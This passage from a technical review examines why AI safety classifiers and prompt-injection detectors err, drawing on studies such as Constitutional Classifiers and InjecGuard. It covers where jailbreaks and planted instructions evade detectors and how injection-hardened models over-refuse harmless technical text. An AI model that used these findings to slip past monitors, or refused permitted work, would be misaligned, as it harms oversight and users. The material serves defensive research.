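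Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but their results table shows that it misses too many harmful ones. A team that believed the probe was too sensitive would raise its threshold, which would make it miss even more.

The last row of the table shows that more data would have worked too. The attention probe could handle long inputs once it had trained on some, so the cause could be described as either missing coverage or an unsuitable architecture. Changing either the training data or the architecture removes most of the errors. Rolling windows are preferable because training on long inputs cost 22 times as much. The activations for the full set of long inputs did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training.

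Rolling windows did much less for other kinds of attack. The probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks, and 42.46% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65% of these two groups, so a more capable classifier may help with them. The new design had nearly solved the one problem it was meant to solve, but a team that looked only at the total number of misses might have judged it a partial failure.

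### Defining what is harmless

An unclear or incomplete policy needs a different repair. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a written "constitution" that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes training examples for each category. One classifier then screens users' messages, and another screens the main model's answers.

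An early classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, partly because the team had chosen its design and thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible. The team then added explicit harmless categories, reset the thresholds, enlarged the training set and rewrote the examples in more ways, such as by translating them. With these changes, a classifier for the same subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic. A narrower one for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

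The fall from 44% to 1.74% does not show which change mattered, but a separate experiment isolated the effect of the harmless categories. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples from those categories, and included a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text in both versions. Including the categories improved robustness by more than 40%, where robustness means the ability to stop attacks without exceeding a set false positive rate.

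Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks, probably because they let the operator set a lower threshold. A classifier that has not been trained on harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false positives, and more attacks pass. Once training brings those scores down, the operator can lower the threshold again.

The team also removed the categories this classifier is not supposed to block, one group at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text on other subjects, such as planning a bank robbery. Leaving out any of the three made the classifiers worse, especially the one that screens answers. The last group is easy to forget, but without it a classifier for chemical weapons can turn into a general classifier of bad intentions that flags a lot of text its policy allows.

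In preliminary work, the team reduced false positives further by finding topics that one version refused too often, adding them to the constitution as harmless categories, and retraining. This adds training data, but only after the diagnosis, and someone has to decide that the topic is acceptable. The paper gives no figures for this step.

Adding examples near the boundary did not always help. Anthropic also used a language model to invent new attacks (automated red teaming), which produced some examples labelled benign as well. The team left all of this data out of training for the chemical-weapons classifiers because the "benign" examples were too similar to the harmful categories and added noise. Yet the same kind of data had improved the classifiers for the wider set of weapons. Schwarz's matched pairs were also close to the boundary, and training on them helped a great deal. Closeness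 alone is therefore unlikely to be the problem. Close examples help or harm depending on how reliable their labels are, so labels that a program attaches to its own output are worth checking.

A classifier can also inherit a definition of harm from the model it is trained from. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained from a plain pretrained language model performed better than those trained from a model already trained to be harmless. They attribute this to safety training bringing its own definition of harm, which can conflict with the constitution's. For example, a safety-trained model might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution makes finer distinctions. If this conflict is causing the errors, a team can avoid it by starting from a different model, without labelling new data.

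### Questions that are too hard for the classifier

The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder collection. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers could not interpret the harder questions well enough to classify them as harmless. If so, a larger classifier should make fewer of these errors.

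They compared classifiers of different sizes, each set to the same robustness, and found that larger ones generally had fewer false positives on both collections, which supports the diagnosis. However, they fixed robustness at only 20%, whereas the complete system stopped more than 95% of attacks in the main test, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size at a realistic threshold. They also did not try adding advanced chemistry as a separate harmless category, which might have helped a small classifier too. A larger classifier costs more to run on every message, so adding the category would be worth trying first.

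The right repair also depends on who uses the product. From a public collection of chatbot conversations, the team drew 1,000 about chemistry. The main model refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is about nine times the 0.38 points measured on general traffic but far below the 26.05% measured on GPQA. A company whose users mostly ask everyday chemistry questions has little reason to pay for a larger classifier based on the GPQA figure, but a company that serves research chemists probably does.

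### Supplying the missing information

Anthropic's output classifier received the main model's answer without the user's request. Some answers are harmful only as a reply to a particular request, so more training on answers alone cannot correct the classifier's failure to flag them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that receives the request and the answer together. Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

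Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the comparison is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about one time in four.

The two designs also protected different versions of Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to matter much. The new design used a larger model to check the answers, so some of the improvement could come from the model's capacity rather than the extra information it received. Two later versions that also received the whole exchange had six vulnerabilities in 767,000 attempts, a rate similar to that of the first exchange classifier. This makes luck a less likely explanation, though the team had by then also changed the underlying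 models, the bounties and the questions.

The case for the repair therefore depends more on the argument than on the count. Some attacks worked because the answer could not be understood without the request, and the new classifier receives both. A more direct test would be to rerun the old classifier on the answers it missed, with the requests included.

The extra information did not make the system refuse more harmless traffic. The older design refused 0.073% of production traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The final version, a cascade of an activation probe and a larger classifier, had a refusal rate of 0.05% in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but that figure came from a different sample of traffic and a classifier with different rules, so their own figure of 0.073% for the older design is the fairer baseline.

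A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million queries. Some of those refusals will be correct, so the rate of wrong refusals is lower still. But as with chemistry, the rate for some groups can be much higher than the average. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't give the rates. Scientists who want to know how often a safeguard will interrupt their work need the rate for scientific requests rather than for all traffic.

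### Breast cancer posts on Instagram

Missing information also led to errors in an image moderation system. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram about the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples, and a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although the platform's rules allowed such images for breast cancer awareness.

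The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, took up the case. According to its *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, the automated systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese. The classifier had correctly detected nudity in the photographs, so training it on more nude photographs would not have helped. The system also had to recognise the words that made the exception apply.

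The Board recommended better detection of text on images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the company improved Instagram's detection of breast cancer context from text and deployed the change in July 2021. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, the change contributed to sending human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. Human review is a sensible use of a signal that may be unreliable, since a person can check whether the exception applies.

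But wrong removals continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concerns 15 posts from October and November 2024. Six had drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four had photographs with captions about people's own experience of the disease. Meta confirms in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it had removed all 15 by mistake and restored them.

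These cases do not show that the repair failed. An error rate cannot be calculated from 15 appeals alone, and neither the Board nor Meta specifies whether software or a person removed the posts. Six of the 15 were on Facebook, while Meta's description of the improved text detection mentions only Instagram. The 2,500 posts are equally hard to interpret, because Meta does not report how many the reviewers kept or how many similar posts the system still removed. The Board also cites Meta's figure of 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April 2023, which has the same limitation.

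A random sample of removals would have settled the matter. In the original case, the Oversight Board had asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. The Board considers that Meta never addressed this recommendation, though it accepted that Meta had carried out the one on text detection. A company can therefore complete a well-chosen repair and still have no public evidence of how many errors remain.

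### Scores that shift between languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports that three language models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plentiful text online, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in six languages with little text online, including Swahili and Burmese. This gap looks like an obvious case for more training data. One possible explanation is that the models cannot recognise harm in the six languages.

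The researchers tested this by subtracting the models' average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, using only the ten well-resourced languages. The difference is a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. These scores also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, mostly with an AUC above 0.85. Removing the direction from the activations made the models refuse far less, so the direction affects refusal as well as predicting harm.

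The level of the scores had changed. Suppose that harmful requests in English average 6, harmless ones average 2, and the threshold is 4. If the averages in Swahili are 3 and −1, the scores rank requests just as well, but most harmful requests now fall below the threshold. A threshold of 1 for Swahili would fix this. Training the model to recognise harm in Swahili would take more work and is unnecessary, because the model can already do it.

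The repair used a small classifier that combined several such directions. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations pushes the model towards refusal, so the system added it when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it when the classifier labelled a request harmless. The researchers first tested this with no examples from the target language, then refitted the classifier and its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, averaged over the six languages.

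| Model | Before the repair | Without target-language examples | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came before the researchers used any examples from the target language. Llama did worse than with no repair at first, and improved only with the 64 examples. A threshold that works in one language may therefore fail in another, so the team has to check each language.

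With the examples, the three models together refused 67.2% of harmful requests. The low-resource language study attributes 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures to classifier errors, compared with 49.7% of Llama's and 32.2% of Qwen's. In the rest, the model answered despite a correct label.

The researchers conclude that adjusting the threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures. That seems optimistic, because these failures remained after they had already set the threshold with examples from each language. Many of the missed requests scored close to the threshold, so lowering it again would catch some of them, but it would also flag more harmless requests, and Gemma was still refusing 25.6% of harmless requests in Yoruba. Fixing the remaining errors may require a classifier that works better in Yoruba, in which case adding more examples could be the right repair.

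The study concerns refusals by language models, but a separate guardrail with one threshold for every language could fail in the same way. A few dozen labelled messages per language are enough for a rough check. If the guardrail ranks the harmful messages well above the harmless ones, the team should reset the threshold. If the ranking is close to random, missing coverage is more likely than the threshold to be the main problem.

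### A guardrail made for a different task

Ray tested Llama Guard 3, which uses a fixed list of harms, on actions by AI agents. Whether such an action is acceptable often depends on whether the agent has permission. The classifier caught 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable actions in a small set of tool calls written for the study. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the instructions that an attacker wanted an agent to follow and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary user tasks.

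Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content cover only part of what an agent's policy forbids. An instruction to transfer money or forward a document may contain no violent, hateful or otherwise harmful wording. Training the guardrail on more examples of its existing categories would not teach it that such an instruction can violate the policy.

However, the test used only 35 attack instructions, so 54% means 19 of them, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Llama Guard 3 also received only the text of each instruction, without the tool call or any earlier context. Whether "send this file to Anna" is a violation depends on who wrote it, and that information was missing from the input. Missing information might therefore explain the misses just as well as a mismatched policy does.

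The two explanations call for different repairs, and a team could test both on the same 132 texts. It could first give the texts and the agent's written policy to a model that accepts a policy as input. If that model caught many more of the attacks at a similar false positive rate, the guardrail's categories would be the likely problem. The team could then add the source of each instruction. If most of the improvement came from adding the source, replacing the guardrail would achieve little unless the new one also received it.

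## A diagnosis and repair followed through: trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Many prompt-injection detectors, which look for planted instructions, also flag harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, identified the words that set off their own detector and retrained it with harmless sentences containing them. Its false alarms on a test of such sentences fell by almost two thirds. But the test and the added training sentences came from the same source, and later studies suggest that this kind of repair helps much less with harmless text from elsewhere.

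### The false alarms and the NotInject test

ProtectAIv2, a widely used open detector, flags the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. To measure how often this happens, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain trigger words.

1. They ranked words by how often they appear in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then looked for words that rank much higher among the attacks. If "ignore" were the 50th most common word in attacks and the 3,000th in ordinary requests, its rank difference would be 2,950.
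2. GPT-4o-mini filtered out words that it did not consider typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise scored the rest from 1 (rare in attacks) to 5 (frequent), and the researchers kept the 113 words that averaged more than 3.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. The same model checked the sentences for anything resembling an attack, and people reviewed them all.

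The table shows how existing models did on NotInject, on other harmless text and on attacks.

| Model | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

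Li and Liu attribute the false alarms to trigger words. This explanation fits ProtectAIv2, which flags NotInject sentences three times as often as other harmless text. It fits the first three models less well, because they also flag about two thirds or more of other harmless text. Every NotInject sentence is harmless, so a model that never flagged anything would get a perfect score, and Llama Guard 3 flags almost nothing.

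### What 435 new attacks did

Li and Liu trained a detector, InjecGuard, by fine-tuning the small language model DeBERTa on 20 public datasets. Attacks in some formats, such as CSV files, were rare in this data, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to generate 435 more in 17 formats. These made up less than 3% of the attacks in the training set.

The team had correctly identified a gap in coverage, and after they filled it, the detector caught 75.95% of test attacks instead of 70.17%. But its accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.22% to 64.31%, which means 37 more false alarms among the 339 sentences. All 435 new samples were attacks, with no harmless emails or CSV files to match. The new samples may have repeated the usual trigger words and so strengthened the link between those words and the "attack" label, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

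### The token check and the repair

To find the words responsible, Li and Liu gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the detector flagged one, they treated that as a sign of bias, which they call the root cause of the false alarms.

A flagged token, like the key tokens left by input reduction, shows how the detector treats a fragment but not how it treats a full sentence. The results after the researchers changed the training data are better evidence.

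The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, then used a language model to screen them. The paper lists only 762 such sentences in its training data, so the screening probably removed the rest. The researchers added these sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. They also tried fine-tuning the existing detector, and compared the repair with an established method for removing shortcuts.

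| Training | Accuracy on NotInject | Accuracy on other harmless text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 75.22% | 78.53% | 70.17% |
| With 435 new attacks | 64.31% | 81.36% | 75.95% |
| With new attacks and repair, fine-tuned | 68.14% | 82.11% | 74.8% |
| With new attacks and repair, from scratch | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |
| With repair only, from scratch | 89.38% | 84.73% | 71.57% |
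| With new attacks and standard shortcut removal | 86.73% | not reported | 65.53% |

Retraining from scratch removed 78 of the 121 false alarms on NotInject, while fine-tuning removed only 13. Fine-tuning may have left most of the old associations in place. A longer fine-tuning run might have worked better, so this result is a reason to try both methods rather than rule out fine-tuning.

Once the training data also contained the harmless sentences, adding the new attacks raised attack detection by almost six points and lowered the NotInject score by only two. Adding the attacks without those sentences lowered the score by 11 points.

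Standard shortcut removal raised only two more false alarms on NotInject than the repair did, but it lowered attack detection by 10.42 points. Trigger words are real evidence of an attack, so a detector that relies on them less is likely to miss more attacks. Harmless examples let the detector keep using these words while it learns contexts in which they don't indicate an attack.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than a list of suspicious features. When Fomin deleted suspected shortcut features from a probe, its accuracy on new datasets barely changed, whereas changing InjecGuard's training data removed most of these errors. However, the repair not only put the flagged tokens in new contexts but also added several hundred short harmless sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. The missing control is retraining with the same number of GPT-4o-mini sentences without those tokens, which would have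 shown how much of the gain depended on the tokens.

Adding more repair data raised accuracy on NotInject but lowered the share of attacks caught. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 generated sentences, accuracy on NotInject was 74.63%, 87.32% and 92.63%, while the share of attacks caught was 80.55%, 77.39% and 71.12%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average across their tests, though only by 0.24 points over 2,000. That average includes NotInject, so their reported NotInject score is slightly optimistic because they had used the same test to choose the setting.

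### When the repair and the test share a source

Li and Liu point out that they did not train on NotInject, which would have made the test unfair. But their appendix shows that they used the same prompt and model, GPT-4o-mini, to write both the repair sentences and the test sentences. Both sets also combine one, two or three suspicious words, and only the method of choosing those words differed.

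The 87.32% therefore shows that the repair works on new sentences of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence that the repair works on sentences people write, because the detector may have partly learned what GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences look like.

The paper's one test from another source uses harmless prompts that resemble attacks, made by the security company Lakera. Accuracy on these rose from 87.86% to 91.15%, so false alarms fell by about a quarter, compared with almost two thirds on NotInject. The Lakera prompts need not contain trigger words, which could explain some of the difference. XSTest could not serve as another independent check because its prompts were in the training data. In Liu's tests, PIGuard (a later name for InjecGuard) also raised a false alarm on harmless text from another source.

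Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested the effect of the source more directly. They trained detectors with harmless examples that resemble attacks, then measured false alarms on test prompts made in a similar style and on security-related prompts from public collections. False alarms almost disappeared on the first set but remained common on the second, even with more training examples of the same kind.

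Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. Shire and Kim found no threshold for any detector they had trained that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged at most 10% of the public prompts. At its most favourable threshold, a detector built on DeBERTa still flagged an average of 22.6% of those prompts over five training runs. In further analysis, a prompt's attack-like structure had the largest effect on false alarms, and its source had a smaller, separate effect. The researchers did not try adding harmless examples from the public collections, so the right repair data might still close the gap.

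The most extreme case of a shared source is training on part of the test set. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, did this openly with NotInject, and the false positive rate on the held-out part fell from 65.2% to 0.6%. On BIPIA, F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.730, but AUC rose slightly, from 0.899 to 0.904, so the detector ranked attacks above harmless text as well as before. The lower F1 probably came from the threshold, which would be easy to reset.

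### A later test with a suspicious result

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tested InjecGuard on requests to six kinds of assistant, such as a travel assistant and a Python assistant. GPT-4o wrote the harmless requests using trigger words from NotInject. InjecGuard flagged 0.88% of the harmless requests to the Python assistant but between 98% and 99.7% of those to each of the other five.

In the five domains other than programming, where the repair appeared to have failed almost completely, InjecGuard also missed 98% to 100% of the attacks. A detector that overreacts to trigger words should not pass nearly every attack. To be wrong this consistently about both attacks and harmless requests, it would have to tell them apart almost perfectly and then give the opposite answer each time.

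Reversed labels in the evaluation could produce this pattern. If the labels were reversed, InjecGuard's true error rates in those domains were below 2%. The results for Fmops are similarly odd, because it flagged 94.4% of NotInject sentences in Li and Liu's test but nothing in *CAPTURE*. Running a few dozen of the requests by hand would show whether the labels were reversed. Until someone does that, these figures are poor evidence for or against the repair.

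Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors, called CaptureGuard, on the public datasets used for InjecGuard plus new examples written by GPT-4o. In the three domains they tested, CaptureGuard flagged at most 2.05% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o had written those requests too. On NotInject, CaptureGuard's accuracy was 79.04%, about four points higher than that of Li and Liu's detector before its repair. The repair raised that detector's accuracy by 14 points. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but it is consistent with the idea that part of InjecGuard's gain came from using the same generator for training and test data.

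### How many false alarms the trigger words explain

Li, Yu and colleagues deleted the trigger words from the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three of them, then compared how often five detectors flagged the original and edited sentences (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, January 2026).

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
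| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger words are the main reason for the false alarms. Their figures support this for ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard 2 but not for the other three detectors. Deepset flagged almost as many sentences after the researchers deleted the words, so a repair like Li and Liu's would probably do little for it. Even the larger drops are hard to interpret exactly, because the researchers did not delete three other words as a control. They did not test InjecGuard.

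### Models trained to resist injection

Some defences, such as StruQ and SecAlign, train the main language model to ignore planted instructions instead of using a separate detector. Their false alarms are usually refusals or unanswered questions, so their false-alarm rates are not comparable with those of detectors.

These models can also learn surface cues other than words, such as a question's position in the prompt. When Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Mistral model trained with SecAlign gave no usable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. The original Mistral model failed on less than 3% of the questions in either position. Training on harmless sentences that contain trigger words would probably not fix an error that depends on position.

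*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, March 2026) studies the same two methods and examines which harmless texts such models refuse. It uses 61 samples of technical documentation, all containing trigger words such as "override" or "bypass". About half cover general topics, such as changing a timeout setting, and the rest cover security, such as certificates in a test environment.

| Model | General topics refused | Security topics refused |
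|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

StruQ refused both groups equally often, while SecAlign refused mainly the security texts. According to Li and Zhao, SecAlign's training included harmless security documentation marked as safe to reduce false alarms. They conclude that this training replaced a broad shortcut, in which any trigger word leads to a refusal, with a narrower one that requires both a trigger word and security vocabulary.

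The difference between the two groups is too large to be chance, but the explanation needs another test. Every sample contains a trigger word, so the models may have been reacting to security vocabulary alone. Adding security texts without trigger words would show whether the combination of trigger words and security vocabulary matters. StruQ and SecAlign are also different training methods, so comparing them does not show how a repair changed one model.

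The refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Li and Zhao selected difficult samples that the original models handled and the defended models tended to refuse. Still, the result is a good reason to test combinations of features after a repair, because a test with trigger words only in everyday sentences would have shown almost no false alarms from SecAlign.

### NotInject scores in September 2026

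Recent guard models make few errors on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates by the number of trigger words in each sentence. The table compares some of its September results with the original InjecGuard scores.

| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard (2024) | 8.85% | 10.62% | 18.58% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
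| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the models in the table except InjecGuard are general safety classifiers, designed to detect harmful content rather than planted instructions. Their low false-alarm rates don't show that they would catch an injection. Llama Guard 3 had a near-perfect score on false alarms in 2024, but its detection rate was 28.3%. A dedicated detector's low false-alarm rate can also rise when the detector is changed. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one component to a rule-based detector raised its false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 of the 339 sentences.

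Several models flag more sentences as the number of trigger words rises, but the words may not be the only cause, because the sentences with one, two and three trigger words also differ in topic. Li and Liu classify 58 of the 113 one-word sentences as everyday questions and 16 as technical, while 19 of the three-word sentences are everyday questions and 41 are technical. Granite Guardian's increase from 2 false alarms to 12 could therefore come partly from the technical topics. Comparing sentences on the same topic with different numbers of trigger words would separate the two effects.

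## Whether targeted repairs hold on new inputs or move the errors elsewhere

A targeted repair usually works on new inputs that closely resemble the added examples, and works less well as the inputs become less similar. It can also cause displacement, lowering one kind of error but raising another. A team can check whether a repair held by testing the old and new classifiers on four sets of inputs, at the same false positive rate and over several training runs.

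### Four test sets

Suppose a classifier flags system administrators' questions about "killing" processes. The team adds harmless technical questions that contain "kill" and retrains.

| Test set | Example | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired cases | The flagged questions that prompted the repair | The diagnosis was wrong, or the training failed |
| New cases with the same cause, from another source | Questions with "kill" from a forum that supplied no training data | The classifier learned the style of the added examples |
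| Cases with related causes | Harmless questions with "wipe", and real threats in technical language | The repair was too narrow, or it moved the errors |
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of recent messages | The repair has side effects that nobody predicted |

The team should keep all four sets out of training. The source of the second set also matters, because InjecGuard's trigger-word repair removed a much larger share of false alarms on sentences from the generator that wrote its training examples than on sentences from other sources.

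The third and fourth sets need both harmful and harmless inputs so that the team can detect both the false negatives and the false positives that a repair introduces elsewhere. A random sample of traffic contains very few harmful messages, so the team has to add some through score-stratified sampling or user reports.

### Comparing at the same false positive rate

A repair can appear to work when it has only shifted the scores. Suppose a classifier misses many veiled threats, so the team adds 500 of them to the training data, all labelled harmful. The retrained classifier is no better at recognising veiled threats, but because its training data contains more harmful examples, it scores every message exactly 0.1 higher.

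| Classifier | Threshold | Veiled threats caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 60% | 2% |
| New | 0.5 | 75% | 5% |
| New | 0.6 | 60% | 2% |
| Old | 0.4 | 75% | 5% |

The last two rows show that the new classifier is no better than the old one. With a threshold of 0.6, it does exactly what the old one did, and the team could have caught 75% of the threats by lowering the old threshold to 0.4. A report that gave only the first two rows, without the last column, would wrongly show a gain of 15 points.

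To avoid this mistake, the team sets each classifier's threshold on a separate sample of ordinary harmless messages so that both flag the same share, then keeps those thresholds for all four tests. The sample has to be large because with 1,000 messages and a target of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so two classifiers that appear matched could have quite different false positive rates. With 10,000 messages, the margin is 0.2 points.

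Comparing the classifiers at the same false positive rate also works for a repair meant to reduce false positives. If the new classifier gives harmless messages lower scores, the team can lower its threshold until it flags as many of them as the old one did, and the improvement will appear as fewer misses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read a language model's internal states with the model's own behaviour at the same false positive rate, and finds the monitors no better.

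### Training more than once

Error rates also vary with the seed, a number that fixes random choices in training such as the order of the examples. Suppose five runs on the old data flag 18%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 24% of harmless technical questions, and five runs on the new data flag 15%, 17%, 18%, 19% and 21%. The average falls from 21% to 18%. A team that trained each version once could have seen anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of three. Even with all ten runs, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time if the new data had no effect.

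The team should also retrain the old version on its original data, because training on the same data can produce different classifiers. Training a third version with as many randomly chosen extra examples as the repair added shows whether the repair helped more than extra data alone would have.

### How broad the added examples are

An early repair for errors on words for groups of people passed most of these tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

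The researchers checked 51 identity terms for similar imbalances and added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced the data separately for each range of lengths. They trained ten copies each of the original classifier, the repaired one and a control whose training data had 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added instead. They tested all thirty on ordinary comments and on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic.

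| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Unevenness of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| With identity-term passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

The last column adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate. This sum fell by 29% with the repair and rose by 5% with the random passages, so the content of the new data caused the improvement. Misses also became slightly more even across terms, although all the added passages were harmless. Each classifier used the threshold at which its two error rates were equal on ordinary comments. The classifiers had almost the same AUC on those comments, so this choice of threshold nearly equalizes their false positive rates.

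The template sentences did not come from Wikipedia articles, so the repair held on a new source. But the templates used terms from the same list, so the test doesn't show what happened to unlisted words. Much of the unevenness also remained. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real comments, which is a harder test than short template sentences.

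Researchers can measure how well a repair works on new kinds of input by training a classifier on some kinds of test case and holding out others. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) did this in *Checking HateCheck*, using HateCheck's 29 tests, which are grouped into 11 classes such as negation and spelling. They started with BERT classifiers trained on tweets and trained them further on HateCheck sentences.

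Accuracy on held-out tests rose significantly when one test at a time was left out of training. It rose even more on sentences about a held-out group of people, probably because these used the same templates as the training sentences with a different group's name. When a whole class of tests was held out, accuracy on that class did not change significantly. Training on one kind of negated sentence helped the classifier with another kind, but training on the other ten classes did not help it with negation.

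After the extra training, the classifiers did much better on HateCheck, but their F1 scores fell significantly on ordinary tweets, which were their main task. Testing only on HateCheck would have missed this decline.

Similar experiments on other tasks gave the same order. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, combined accuracy on ordinary data and on the functional tests into one score. For sentiment classification, the score was 72.9 without training on the tests. With training, the average across methods was 86.0 for held-out tests, 78.2 for held-out classes and 69.5 for held-out types of test, such as checking that a harmless edit leaves the prediction unchanged. For paraphrase recognition, the score was 74.7 without this training and averaged 75.0, 72.2 and 71.6 with it, so the training improved the score very little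 even on closely related tests.

Adding more examples of the same kind does not make a repair work on a wider range of inputs. Shire and Kim's detectors still raised too many false alarms on public prompts when the number of curated harmless prompts in training rose from 100 to 419. A few dozen prompts from several sources would have been a better use of effort than another 300 of the same style, or at least a more informative experiment.

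### Examples of both labels, and what differs between them

When a feature appears with only one label in the added examples, the repair can create a new shortcut. HateCheck includes misspelled hate, such as words with spaces between the letters, but no harmless sentences written that way. After training on HateCheck, one of Luz de Araujo and Roth's classifiers mislabeled a harmless tweet whose request for a scholarship was written with spaces between the letters. The probability it gave to the correct label fell from 98% to 1%.

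One remedy is to add pairs of similar texts with opposite labels, and the result depends on what differs within each pair. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained hate speech and sexism classifiers with and without such pairs, which people had made by changing a text as little as possible to reverse its label. They tested the classifiers on HateCheck sentences and on tweets that contained words for groups of people. The table shows the results for BERT.

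| Test | False positive rate, without and with pairs | False negative rate, without and with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
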